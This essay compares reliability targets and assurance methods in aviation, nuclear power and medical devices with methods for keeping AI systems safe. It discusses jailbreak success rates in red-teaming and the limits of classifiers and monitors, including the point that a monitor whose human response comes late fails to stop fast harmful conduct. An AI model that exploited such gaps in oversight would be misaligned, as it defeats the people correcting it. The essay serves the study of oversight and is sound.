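# Engineering reliability standards as a benchmark for AI alignment and oversight

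## What counts as reliable in safety engineering?

Safety engineering aims to keep technical systems, such as aircraft, nuclear reactors and medical devices, from harming people. It began around 1950 in response to the risks of space flight and some military technology. Safety engineers define "reliable" exactly, in terms of the probability that a device meets its specification over a stated time and under stated conditions. People discussing artificial intelligence use the word more loosely. Some say that current methods control AI systems reliably and others deny it, but nobody can check either claim without an agreed measure.

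In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, compared failure rates in safety engineering and AI. A safety engineer might aim for no more than one unsafe failure per million operations or hours. Evaluations of AI models at the time reported that people trying to get past the safeguards succeeded in tens of percent of cases. McDermid, Jia and Habli thought this looked very far from acceptable, but they also questioned the comparison, because the risk depends on where and how people use the system. It is also unclear whether the two figures measure the same thing.

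### A valve on a fuel tank

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm if nothing intervenes. At a fuel depot, one hazard is a tank that has reached its safe limit while petrol is still flowing in. A safety function is a specified action that a system must perform to prevent or limit a particular hazard, such as closing the tank's inlet valve when the petrol reaches a set height. Engineers specify these functions precisely. For example, an overview of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, describes a valve that should open in two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar (IEC, 2022). Because the specification includes a trigger, an action and a time limit, an investigator can tell afterwards whether the function worked.

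A demand is an occasion when the safety function is needed. Most deliveries place no demand on the shut-off valve, because the staff watch a gauge and stop the flow in time. A demand occurs when that ordinary control fails.

In December 2005, a safety function failed when it was needed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The Control of Major Accident Hazards Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), the British regulators' account of the causes, gives the sequence. At 3.05 in the morning the gauge on Tank 912 stopped registering the rising petrol, so none of its three alarms could sound. A separate switch, set at a higher level than the alarms, should then have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it did not work. In engineering terms, this was one demand on the safety function, and the function failed on it. By 5.37 petrol was spilling from vents in the tank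 roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour exploded just after six. It was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was nearly empty. The blast injured over 40 people but killed nobody.

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average probability that a safety function fails when a demand comes. For a function that acts rarely, it gives the frequency of accidents by a simple product:

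accident frequency = demand frequency × PFD

IEC works through a case in which an accident that kills one person would happen about once in ten years without protection. A safety function that cuts this risk by a factor of 80, which means a PFD of 1/80 or 0.0125, lengthens the interval to about 800 years but does not make the accident less deadly. If the same valve protected a tank that needed it every year, the interval would be 80 years, even though the valve would be just as reliable.

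Some functions, such as an aircraft's flight-control computer, have to work continuously rather than respond to separate demands. Engineers measure these by their failure rate, the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. According to *IEC61508-Compliant Safety System*, an account of the standard by the control-equipment maker Yokogawa, a function that acts once a year or less counts as "low demand" and is measured by its probability of failure on demand (PFD). Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) cites a requirement of each kind: one failure in a thousand demands for the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, and one in a billion per flight hour for flight control. The second number is a million times smaller, but one requirement is per demand and the other is per hour, so comparing their strictness requires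 knowing how often demands occur.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* models a program as failing on each input with a small constant probability p. The chance of at least one failure in n inputs is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A flight computer that reads ten inputs a second receives 360,000 on a ten-hour flight. For the chance of failure over that flight to be one in a billion, p must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. By the same formula, if an AI service's safeguards failed on one prohibited request in a million, the chance of at least one failure over a million such requests would be about 63 per cent.

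### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has studied accidents in computer-controlled systems for about four decades, distinguishes reliability from safety in *Engineering a Safer World*. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A system can have either property without the other.

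The Mars Polar Lander was reliable but unsafe. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced a burst of spurious signals, as expected. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the descent engines, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their specifications, but the designers had missed the interaction between them.

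A component can also be unreliable but safe. Suppose the depot's inlet valve springs shut whenever its power supply flickers. The valve is unreliable because it interrupts deliveries every week, but every failure leaves the tank in a safe state. Engineers call this fail-safe design. People can also prevent accidents by behaving unreliably, as in Leveson's example of operators who ignore a prescribed procedure because it is dangerous in the circumstances.

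Reliability and safety are also distinct in language models, the AI systems that produce text. A model that accurately answered every question, including questions about making weapons, would be perfectly reliable against a specification that mentioned only accuracy, but it would be unsafe. A model that refused every harmful request would be safe in at least that respect, but it would be a poor product if it also refused half of all harmless requests.

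A claim of reliability is only as good as the specification behind it. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that none of the hundreds she had seen came from faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Her evidence is one expert's experience, not a random sample. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found a similar but less extreme result when it traced a small set of 34 incidents involving industrial control systems to their primary causes. According to its figures, reproduced by IEC, 44 per cent of the causes lay in the specification, 15 per cent in design and implementation, and 6 per cent in installation and commissioning. About two thirds of the failures were therefore already present when the systems entered service.

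The "given conditions" in the definition matter as much as the requirements. Leveson's example is guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in Ariane 5.

### Random and systematic failure

Engineers classify failures by cause. A random failure comes from wear or chance in hardware, such as a valve sticking or a resistor burning out. Engineers can't predict which valve will stick next, but they can estimate how often valves stick by running enough of them. A systematic failure comes from a fault that people introduced in specification, design or maintenance, and it recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it recur.

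The failure of the high-level switch at Buncefield was systematic. The switch needed a padlock to hold its lever in the working position, but the supplier had not explained this to the installers, who seem to have thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and left it off. After each periodic test, the lever was therefore either left in the inoperable position or free to fall into it. Statistics on how fast such switches wear out would not have predicted this failure. According to IEC, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, then had to address systematic ones as systems grew more complex. That shift led to safety integrity levels (SILs), the four bands in IEC 61508 that each link a tolerable failure probability to a required rigour of development.

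Software has only systematic failures. Programs don't wear out, and as Butler and Finelli point out, their faults are there from the first day. Littlewood argues that a failure rate still makes sense for software, even though a program is either correct or incorrect, because "systematic" describes the fault and not when failures occur. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time until someone repairs the fault. But nobody knows when such an input will next turn up, and this uncertainty is enough to give the failures a rate.

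Butler and Finelli reproduce data from an experiment in which researchers removed faults from a program one at a time. The program still failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair, but on fewer than one in a thousand after the sixth. Faults also differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Littlewood cites an analysis of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

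Leveson objects to using numbers of this kind to vouch for a whole system. In the same column, she argues that most probabilistic assessments count only random hardware failures, assume that these are independent, and leave out software and human decisions. Her objection does not really contradict Littlewood, who claims only that a given program in a given environment fails at some rate, and that testers can sometimes estimate it.

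Like other software, a trained AI model does not wear out, because its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers fixed by training. The chips that run it can fail at random, but that is a hardware failure. Many models choose their words partly by chance, so a model may refuse a request on one occasion and answer the same request on the next. This is still systematic failure, because design and training set the odds. Ordinary software can be just as hard to predict, since a failure may depend on what other programs on the machine are doing, and Littlewood takes this as a further reason to work with probabilities.

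A program's failure rate depends on both the program and its inputs. Engineers call the distribution of inputs and conditions in real use the operational profile, and Littlewood warns that test results from one environment do not predict reliability in another. This warning matters even more for AI systems, because some users deliberately look for inputs that cause failures. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI system to do what its training or safeguards should prevent. In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and search for such failures, usually so that the developer can fix them.

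This settles part of the doubt about the figures McDermid and colleagues compared. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) is an average over the demands that arise in use, while a red team's success rate covers only attempts that skilled people designed to succeed. The true PFD could be far lower than that rate if few real users try anything similar, or could approach it if a working jailbreak spreads and most people with harmful intentions adopt it. The success rate alone is not enough to tell which.

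### The safety functions of three AI methods

Alignment training shapes the model's own behaviour. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. In a variant, an AI system makes the comparisons. The safety function would be that the model itself declines a prohibited request, or refrains from a harmful action, whenever the need arises. No separate device backs it up. McDermid and colleagues liken improving the model in this way to developing a high-integrity component. The nearest thing to a specification is a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which lists objectives, rules and default behaviours.

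A classifier sorts inputs or outputs into permitted and prohibited. It can be a separate model or a probe, which is a small detector that reads the main model's internal signals. Its safety function is to block prohibited inputs before they reach the model, or prohibited outputs before they reach the user. Of the three methods, this is the most similar to the valve on the tank. Each prohibited request is a demand, and the PFD is the share of these requests that get through in real use. Blocking a harmless request, like a valve shutting without cause, makes the system less useful but does not change the PFD.

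Monitoring means watching a model's actions, outputs or written reasoning to detect and stop harmful conduct. The watcher may be a person or another model. A demand arises each time the model begins to do something harmful, and the safety function is to stop it before the harm is done. IEC describes a safety function as a loop of three parts: a sensor, a logic solver that decides, and a final element that acts. A monitor supplies only the first two, so detection alone does not fulfil the function. If the final element is an employee who reads an alert the next morning, that delay is part of the safety function's response time, and the function fails for harmful conduct that takes minutes, even if the monitor raised the alarm.

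## How low a failure rate do aviation, nuclear power and medicine require?

To set a required failure rate, engineers decide how often they could tolerate an accident, estimate how often it would happen without protection, and design the safety function to reduce its frequency to the tolerable level. The required rate varies by hazard, even within one factory or aircraft. Littlewood mentions an American air traffic control system with a limit of three seconds' expected downtime a year, and a figure of one failure in a trillion hours discussed for some railway applications.

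### The four levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the parent of more specific standards for railways, machinery and the process industries. Its four safety integrity levels (SILs) cover these ranges:

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
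| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper one. A SIL 1 function may fail on just under one demand in ten, and a SIL 4 function on just under one in 10,000.

The two columns match for a function that acts about once a year. If such a function fails on one demand in a thousand, it fails dangerously once in a thousand years on average, which is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour (a year has 8,760 hours). In both columns, this function is close to the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

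To see how engineers choose a level, suppose that the flow into a fuel tank escapes ordinary control once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Without a shut-off valve, each of these events would cause a fatal explosion. The operator is prepared to tolerate such an explosion with a frequency of 5 in 100,000 a year, or once in 20,000 years. Dividing the tolerable frequency by the demand frequency gives the required PFD:

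0.00005 per year ÷ 0.1 per year = 0.0005

The valve may therefore fail on one demand in 2,000, which puts it in SIL 3.

If ordinary control failed once a year, the required PFD would be 0.00005, in SIL 4. If it failed at the original rate but the depot had another protection that prevented the explosion 99 times in 100, the valve would need a PFD of only 0.05, in SIL 1. The operator can count the other protection only if it and the valve fail independently. SIL 4 is the highest level, so an operator who needs a PFD below 0.00001 has to add a different kind of safeguard or reduce how often the valve is needed.

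A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a specific safety function, such as closing a valve before a tank overflows. A phrase like "SIL 2 software" therefore means little until someone specifies which dangerous failure it refers to. Earning a level requires meeting both the target failure rate and the standard's separate requirements for redundancy and rigour of development.

Someone still has to judge which accident frequency is tolerable, because the arithmetic doesn't determine it. Littlewood describes this as a question of what risk society regards as acceptable, usually as judged by regulators. IEC 61508 offers an example scheme. In one widely reproduced version, an accident that kills several people is unacceptable in any circumstances if it happens more than once in 100,000 years. An accident that kills one person at the frequency in the example above falls into a less severe class.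 The operator may accept that risk only if reducing it further is impracticable or the cost of doing so is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

The number of installations matters too. If a thousand depots each had a fatal explosion once in 20,000 years, the industry would have one every 20 years. A frequency that one operator finds tolerable may not be tolerable to a regulator responsible for all of them.

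### Aviation and one in a billion

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, ties the permitted probability of a failure to the severity of its effects. Its rule for airliners, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since September 2024, states the permitted probabilities in words, and the accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives numbers. Both apply to "failure conditions", which are effects on the aircraft or the people in it, whatever combination of faults caused them.

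| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability | Average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
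| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

An "extremely improbable" condition is not expected to occur during the entire operating life of all aircraft of a given type. A "remote" condition is not expected to occur on any individual aircraft, but may occur several times across a number of them.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde, as the FAA guidance recounts. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems accounted for a tenth of these, and concluded that systems should cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the probabilities, which they found onerous and somewhat impractical. So they assumed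 that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, and the values have not changed since they were derived for Concorde. The derivation is rough because nobody had counted the hundred conditions. An aircraft with 500 of them, each exactly at the limit, would reach five times the original budget. A large fleet can also have accidents even if every condition meets the limit of one in a billion. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours accumulates 50 million hours. At the limit, any one condition would have about a 5 per cent chance of occurring in that time, and a hundred such conditions would together produce about five catastrophes.

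The FAA keeps the values because aircraft designed under the whole system of rules have had an acceptable safety record, not because it treats them as goals for the accident rate. It says that meeting the number is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. It also allows some latitude because data on component failures are imprecise, so a calculated probability of three in a billion can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion.

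However, manufacturers can't always average a failure's risk over the whole flight. If a failure is dangerous only during landing, its risk has to meet the limit for the landing alone, and the manufacturer can't include the hours of cruising in the average.

#### No catastrophe from a single failure

The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. It would not normally accept a design in which the failure of one part would bring down the aircraft, even if the manufacturer could show that the part would fail only once in a trillion hours. The designer has to assume that the part will fail and show that something else keeps the aircraft flying.

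This rule also covers multiple failures, which the FAA counts as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two identical flight computers, for example, would give no protection against a programming fault that stopped both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several protections at once.

A narrow exception covers failures so implausible that any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude they would not occur. Manufacturers may not use probability calculations to argue that a failure qualifies. Other rules deal with a few dangers that redundancy can't remove, such as an engine rotor bursting out of its casing.

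I think the reason for the rule is clear from what the guidance says about calculation.

The FAA generally considers a quantitative analysis alone insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable, because the inputs and methods are uncertain. A second line of defence still helps if the estimate for the first is wrong.

In a redundant system, a backup can break without anyone noticing, as the high-level switch at Buncefield did. The FAA calls this a latent failure, and its 2024 rule sets extra conditions where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding further protection is impractical. The probability that a hidden failure is already present must not exceed one in a thousand, and once it is present, the remaining failures needed for a catastrophe must still be remote, or about 10⁻⁵ per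 flight hour. A design exactly at both limits would have a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times too high, so the designer has to do better on at least one of them.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators count accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025 by the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), there was no way to quantify the risk of the most common type of reactor until 1975. Before then, regulators relied on cautious assumptions about hypothetical accidents and did not directly address how safe a reactor needed to be.

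People had suggested numbers before then. In 1973 the staff of the NRC's predecessor proposed that accidents exposing the public to more than a set radiation dose should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of independent experts, suggested a far weaker requirement, applying the same frequency to a much worse accident, comparable to the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

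After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the committee drew up a fuller set of trial goals, using coal as a comparison. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours generated. For the same output from a nuclear plant, it proposed an upper limit of ten delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. It also proposed a goal of one large-scale fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years, and a separate limit on how often a melt should lead to a large release of radioactive material. It added the separate limit because it doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that melts were much rarer than the goal, given complications such as earthquakes and sabotage.

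The policy that the NRC adopted in 1986 starts from the health of people living near a plant. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to their risk of prompt death from all other accidents, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 per cent to their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Engineers can't easily design to such goals, so they use two intermediate measures:

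- Core damage frequency is how often the reactor's fuel suffers serious damage. The NRC has a subsidiary goal of one in 10,000 reactor-years.
- Large early release frequency is how often a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away. NRC (1998) staff described it as a guideline derived from the health goals. The usual figure is one in 100,000 reactor-years.

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to produce estimates they can compare with these figures. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power, and trace what happens as each safety function works or fails. They estimate the probability of each failure from data on components and human performance, then multiply along each path to core damage and add up the results. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators fail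 to start one time in a thousand, and staff fail to restore power in time in one case out of five. This path contributes 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2, or one in 100,000 a year, which is a tenth of the core damage goal. If the containment building then failed early in one case out of ten, the path would contribute one in a million a year to large early releases. A further stage of analysis uses data on weather, population and evacuation to estimate deaths.

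These figures are less legally binding than the aviation rules. The NRC told its staff to state in the policy that the safety goals are "goals" and not limits. In the NRC's *Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, the advisory committee noted that the goals describe how safe plants should be on average, and recommended adding risk limits for individual plants. An individual reactor could therefore be less safe than the goal without breaking a rule.

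#### Sizewell B

British practice also limits how much reliability an operator may claim for any one computer-based protection system. Regulators are very cautious about claims of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, however carefully the builders worked, because a hidden design fault could make the whole system fail.

The software-based protection system at Sizewell B had a less ambitious requirement still, of no more than one failure in a thousand demands. On its own, this would not be enough for common faults. If a fault required the reactor to shut down once a year, the system would fail to respond about once in a thousand years, ten times more often than the American goal for core damage. Sizewell B therefore has a second protection system, which uses hard-wired magnetic logic instead of computers. If that system also failed once in a thousand demands, and independently of the first,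 both would fail together about once in a million years.

Littlewood calls the reliability requirements of nuclear protection systems fairly modest, and notes that it may be possible to test such systems over long sequences of demands. The plant's designers could accept a modest reliability requirement for the software because they did not depend on it alone.

### Medical devices

Medical device makers have no numerical limit equivalent to one in a billion. ISO 14971, the main international standard for managing the risks of these devices, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Manufacturers have to identify hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them and judge what remains. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but are expected to take account of regulations, the state of the art and the concerns of patients and others. Two makers of infusion pumps,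 which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, could therefore accept different probabilities of the same overdose and both follow the standard.

The threshold is flexible because the acceptable risk depends on the device's benefit. A one in a thousand chance of a fatal complication might be acceptable for an implant that saves most recipients from dying within a year, but not for a thermometer. However, the manufacturer that sets the threshold also profits from selling the device, so patient safety depends heavily on how closely regulators examine the manufacturer's reasoning.

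A companion standard for medical software, IEC 62304, has three classes based on the harm that could follow if the software failed:

| Class | Worst harm to which the software could contribute |
|---|---|
| A | No injury or damage to health |
| B | Injury that is not serious |
| C | Death or serious injury |

Since a 2015 amendment, manufacturers have assigned the class after accounting for protections outside the software. Class A therefore also covers software that can contribute to a hazardous situation, provided those protections keep the risk acceptable. The class determines how much development work and documentation the manufacturer must complete.

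When assigning the class, manufacturers must assume that the probability of software failure is 1, so they cannot justify a lower class by arguing that a program rarely fails. They can still consider the chance that a failure would injure someone. For example, if a fault in an infusion pump's software could cause a fatal dose, the software belongs in class C even if it has run for years without error. A mechanical limiter that prevents an overdose could justify a lower class, since it would work whatever the software did.

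The three industries handle software differently. British nuclear regulators accept a failure probability for software but are wary of very low ones. Medical device makers assume that software will fail when they classify it. The FAA uses its numbers only for hazards that are "statistically controllable", and addresses design mistakes by requiring more rigorous development when a malfunction would have more severe effects.

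### What the targets cover

These industries do not share one number, and their figures are hard to rank because they measure different things. The nuclear goal of one in 10,000 is per year, which converts to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about eleven times aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour. The aviation limit applies to a single failure condition, while the nuclear goal covers every path to core damage in the plant. An aircraft with a hundred catastrophic conditions, each at the limit, would have a total rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, about nine times the hourly rate for core damage. Which industry is stricter therefore depends on whether one compares single conditions or totals. The outcomes also differ, since core damage does not necessarily kill anyone.

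At one demand a year, the flight control requirement is about a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's, although the raw figures differ by a factor of a million.

All these targets apply to specified hazards. An airliner's entertainment system can fail on every flight without breaching a probability requirement, because its failure has no effect on safety. A language model's overall error rate has no counterpart in the tables above, because it counts both a wrong release date for a film and useful help with a biological weapon as errors. Only the second could justify a target like those for a reactor or an aircraft.

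The numbers also mostly describe accidents rather than attacks. The FAA excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from the external events that manufacturers consider in this analysis. Many of the failures that concern AI developers begin with someone trying to cause them, so a target borrowed from aviation would have to be extended to cover deliberate acts.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses a failure rate of one in a billion only as a "motivating analogy". He argues that a specific threshold makes little sense for alignment because researchers lack base rates and well-defined failure modes, and the systems keep changing. He still thinks stronger evidence should be required where a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse.

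His objection is a stronger argument against copying aviation's number than against the method of allocation. Suppose that once a year someone asks an AI service for help that would make a fatal attack possible, and that society would tolerate one such attack in a thousand years. The safeguards could then fail on one in a thousand of these requests. If there were a hundred such requests a year, the safeguards could fail on only one in 100,000. The request rates and the tolerated attack rate are invented, and a developer using the method would have to defend real estimates of both before claiming that any bypass rate was low enough.

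## What must be shown besides a low failure rate?

The main safety standards rarely require measuring how often software fails. They specify what developers must do while building a program and what records they must keep, and they require more work where a failure could do more harm. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, does not let engineers convert a program's level of rigour into a failure rate for their safety calculations.

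### Aircraft software

RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards, published DO-178C in 2011, and the FAA accepts it as one way to meet its software rules. The developer gives the software a design assurance level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet, such as showing that the code complies with the detailed requirements. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

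| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No code coverage required |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No code coverage required |

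The largest step is from D to C. At level D the developer tests the program against its main requirements but does not have to check the source code itself. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 12 more of its objectives need an independent check.

Much of the work consists of tracing the links between requirements and code. If the depot's shut-off valve were aircraft equipment, one requirement might be that the valve closes within two seconds of the petrol reaching the set height. The designers would break this into more detailed requirements, such as that the program reads the level switch every tenth of a second and sends the closing signal after two positive readings. They would then link each detailed requirement to the lines of code that carry it out and the tests that check it. Developers can follow these links from the requirements to find anything the programmers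 forgot, and back from the code to find anything nobody asked for, which they must justify or remove.

The tests come from the requirements, so they may never run some parts of the code. Developers therefore measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests run. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

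Suppose the program closes the valve if petrol is flowing and either the gauge or the high-level switch shows a full tank. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Petrol flowing? | Gauge shows full? | Switch shows full? | Close the valve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
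| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether petrol is flowing, and their outcomes differ, so the petrol flow affects the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the gauge, and tests 3 and 4 for the switch. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so ten conditions could take as few as 11, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

Suppose the programmer wrote "and" instead of "or", so that the valve closes only if the gauge and the switch both show a full tank. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, would be enough at level B, and the faulty program would pass both. It would fail test 1, because the valve would stay open. However, MC/DC can't reveal a bad requirement. If the set height is too close to the top of the tank, the program will pass every test and the tank will still overflow.

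Independent checking deals with a similar problem. A programmer who misreads a requirement will probably misread it again when writing the test, and the wrong program will then pass.

The industry's record with these methods is good. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The methods are slow and expensive but quite elementary, mainly code review, automated analysis and testing. Like Leveson, Bloomfield and Rushby trace the accidents to flaws in the safety requirements themselves. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of them crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. The designers had not accounted for how likely and how dangerous that sensor fault was.

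This record covers programs that people wrote to explicit requirements, for aircraft flown by trained crews. It is not evidence that the same process would work for other kinds of software. It also can't show how much MC/DC or any other single step contributes, because the most critical aircraft software goes through every step.

### Techniques in IEC 61508-3

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which deals with software, leaves developers more choice. It lists dozens of techniques and grades each of them for each safety integrity level (SIL). A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to record the reason and agree it with the assessor. The grades for test coverage and for formal methods, which use mathematics to specify what a program must do, are as follows:

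| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run every statement | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Tests take every branch | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| MC/DC | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal methods for the requirements | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

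Engineers calculate a probability of failure on demand (PFD) or an hourly failure rate for a safety function's hardware and compare it with the band for the required safety integrity level (SIL). For the software, they show that they used techniques suited to that level, and they usually don't include a number for systematic failures.

The level also affects who assesses the result. One independent person may be enough at SIL 1, but SIL 4 requires an independent organisation.

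### The safety case

In many industries, the developer or operator has to explain why a system is safe, which test records alone don't do. The explanation takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

Safety cases come from British nuclear regulation. In 1957 a reactor fire at Windscale, in north-west England, released radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. Parliament then introduced licences for nuclear sites, and regulators came to require each licence holder to justify the site's safety in writing. The standard licence conditions now cover design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning, so the operator must maintain the safety case for as long as the plant exists. Britain extended the method to offshore oil and gas after an explosion and fire on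 the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Some AI developers now write safety cases for their most capable models.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. At the fuel depot, the main claim might be that the shut-off valve makes an overflow tolerably rare. The argument would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the set height leaves enough time to stop the flow, that the valve and switch rarely break, and that staff leave the switch in working order after each test. Each needs evidence. At Buncefield, a reviewer looking for evidence of the last claim might have discovered that nobody had fitted the padlock.

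The argument concerns a particular use, so it doesn't automatically apply to another. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home, the robot moves among frail people, so the argument would depend on limits to the force it can exert. In the factory, the people most at risk are maintenance workers, and the most important protection may be a way to disable the robot before they approach.

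The weak point is often the step from evidence to claim. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measurement from the useful conclusion drawn from it, and want a stated theory to connect the two. A report that testers spent a thousand hours attacking an AI system and found no way past its safeguards is a measurement. The useful conclusion would be that attackers will rarely succeed once the system is in public use. To draw that conclusion, the developer needs reasons to think the testers were as skilled, numerous and persistent as the attackers will be.

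Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be about its safety. An engineer might be 95 per cent confident that a valve fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand, and so expect to be wrong about one in twenty claims held with that confidence. More evidence can raise the engineer's confidence even though the valve's failure rate stays the same.

The main danger of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. To counter this habit, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing specific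 doubts into the case. The people writing the case must then refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

### Eight requirements for a safety function

No single standard contains exactly the following list, but it combines what the standards above require of a safety function:

1. Specified safety function. The developer states which hazard the function addresses, what triggers it, what it must do and how quickly.
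2. Target. The developer sets a tolerable probability of failure on demand or failure rate per hour, based on how much harm is tolerable and how often the function will be needed.
3. Evidence under operating conditions. The tests or service records match the operational profile, including deliberate attacks if the function has to withstand them.
4. Understood failure modes. The developer knows how the function can fail, what triggers each kind of failure and what happens next.
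5. Independent protections. No single failure leads to the worst outcome, and no common cause defeats all the protections together.
6. Control of changes. The developer knows exactly which version the evidence describes, works out what each change could affect and repeats the relevant checks.
7. Tests for hidden failures. Staff carry out proof tests, which are periodic checks that reveal a broken protection before a demand does.
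8. Independent assessment. People who did not build the function examine the evidence, and their independence increases with the possible harm.

Industries differ in how they impose the eight. For example, medical device makers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, and DO-178C leaves proof tests to the wider rules for aircraft systems.

If engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a guard to compensate. A guard is a simpler and better understood device that checks the component's behaviour as it runs. It works well where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Engineers still need a specification, because the guard's designers have to know what it should stop.

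### Standards for machine learning

Learned models do not fit this system well. Training sets a model's weights, and nobody writes its rules one by one. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that engineers can't interpret these weights well enough to link them to requirements. Structural coverage also stops being informative, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree and a single test can therefore produce 100 per cent coverage.

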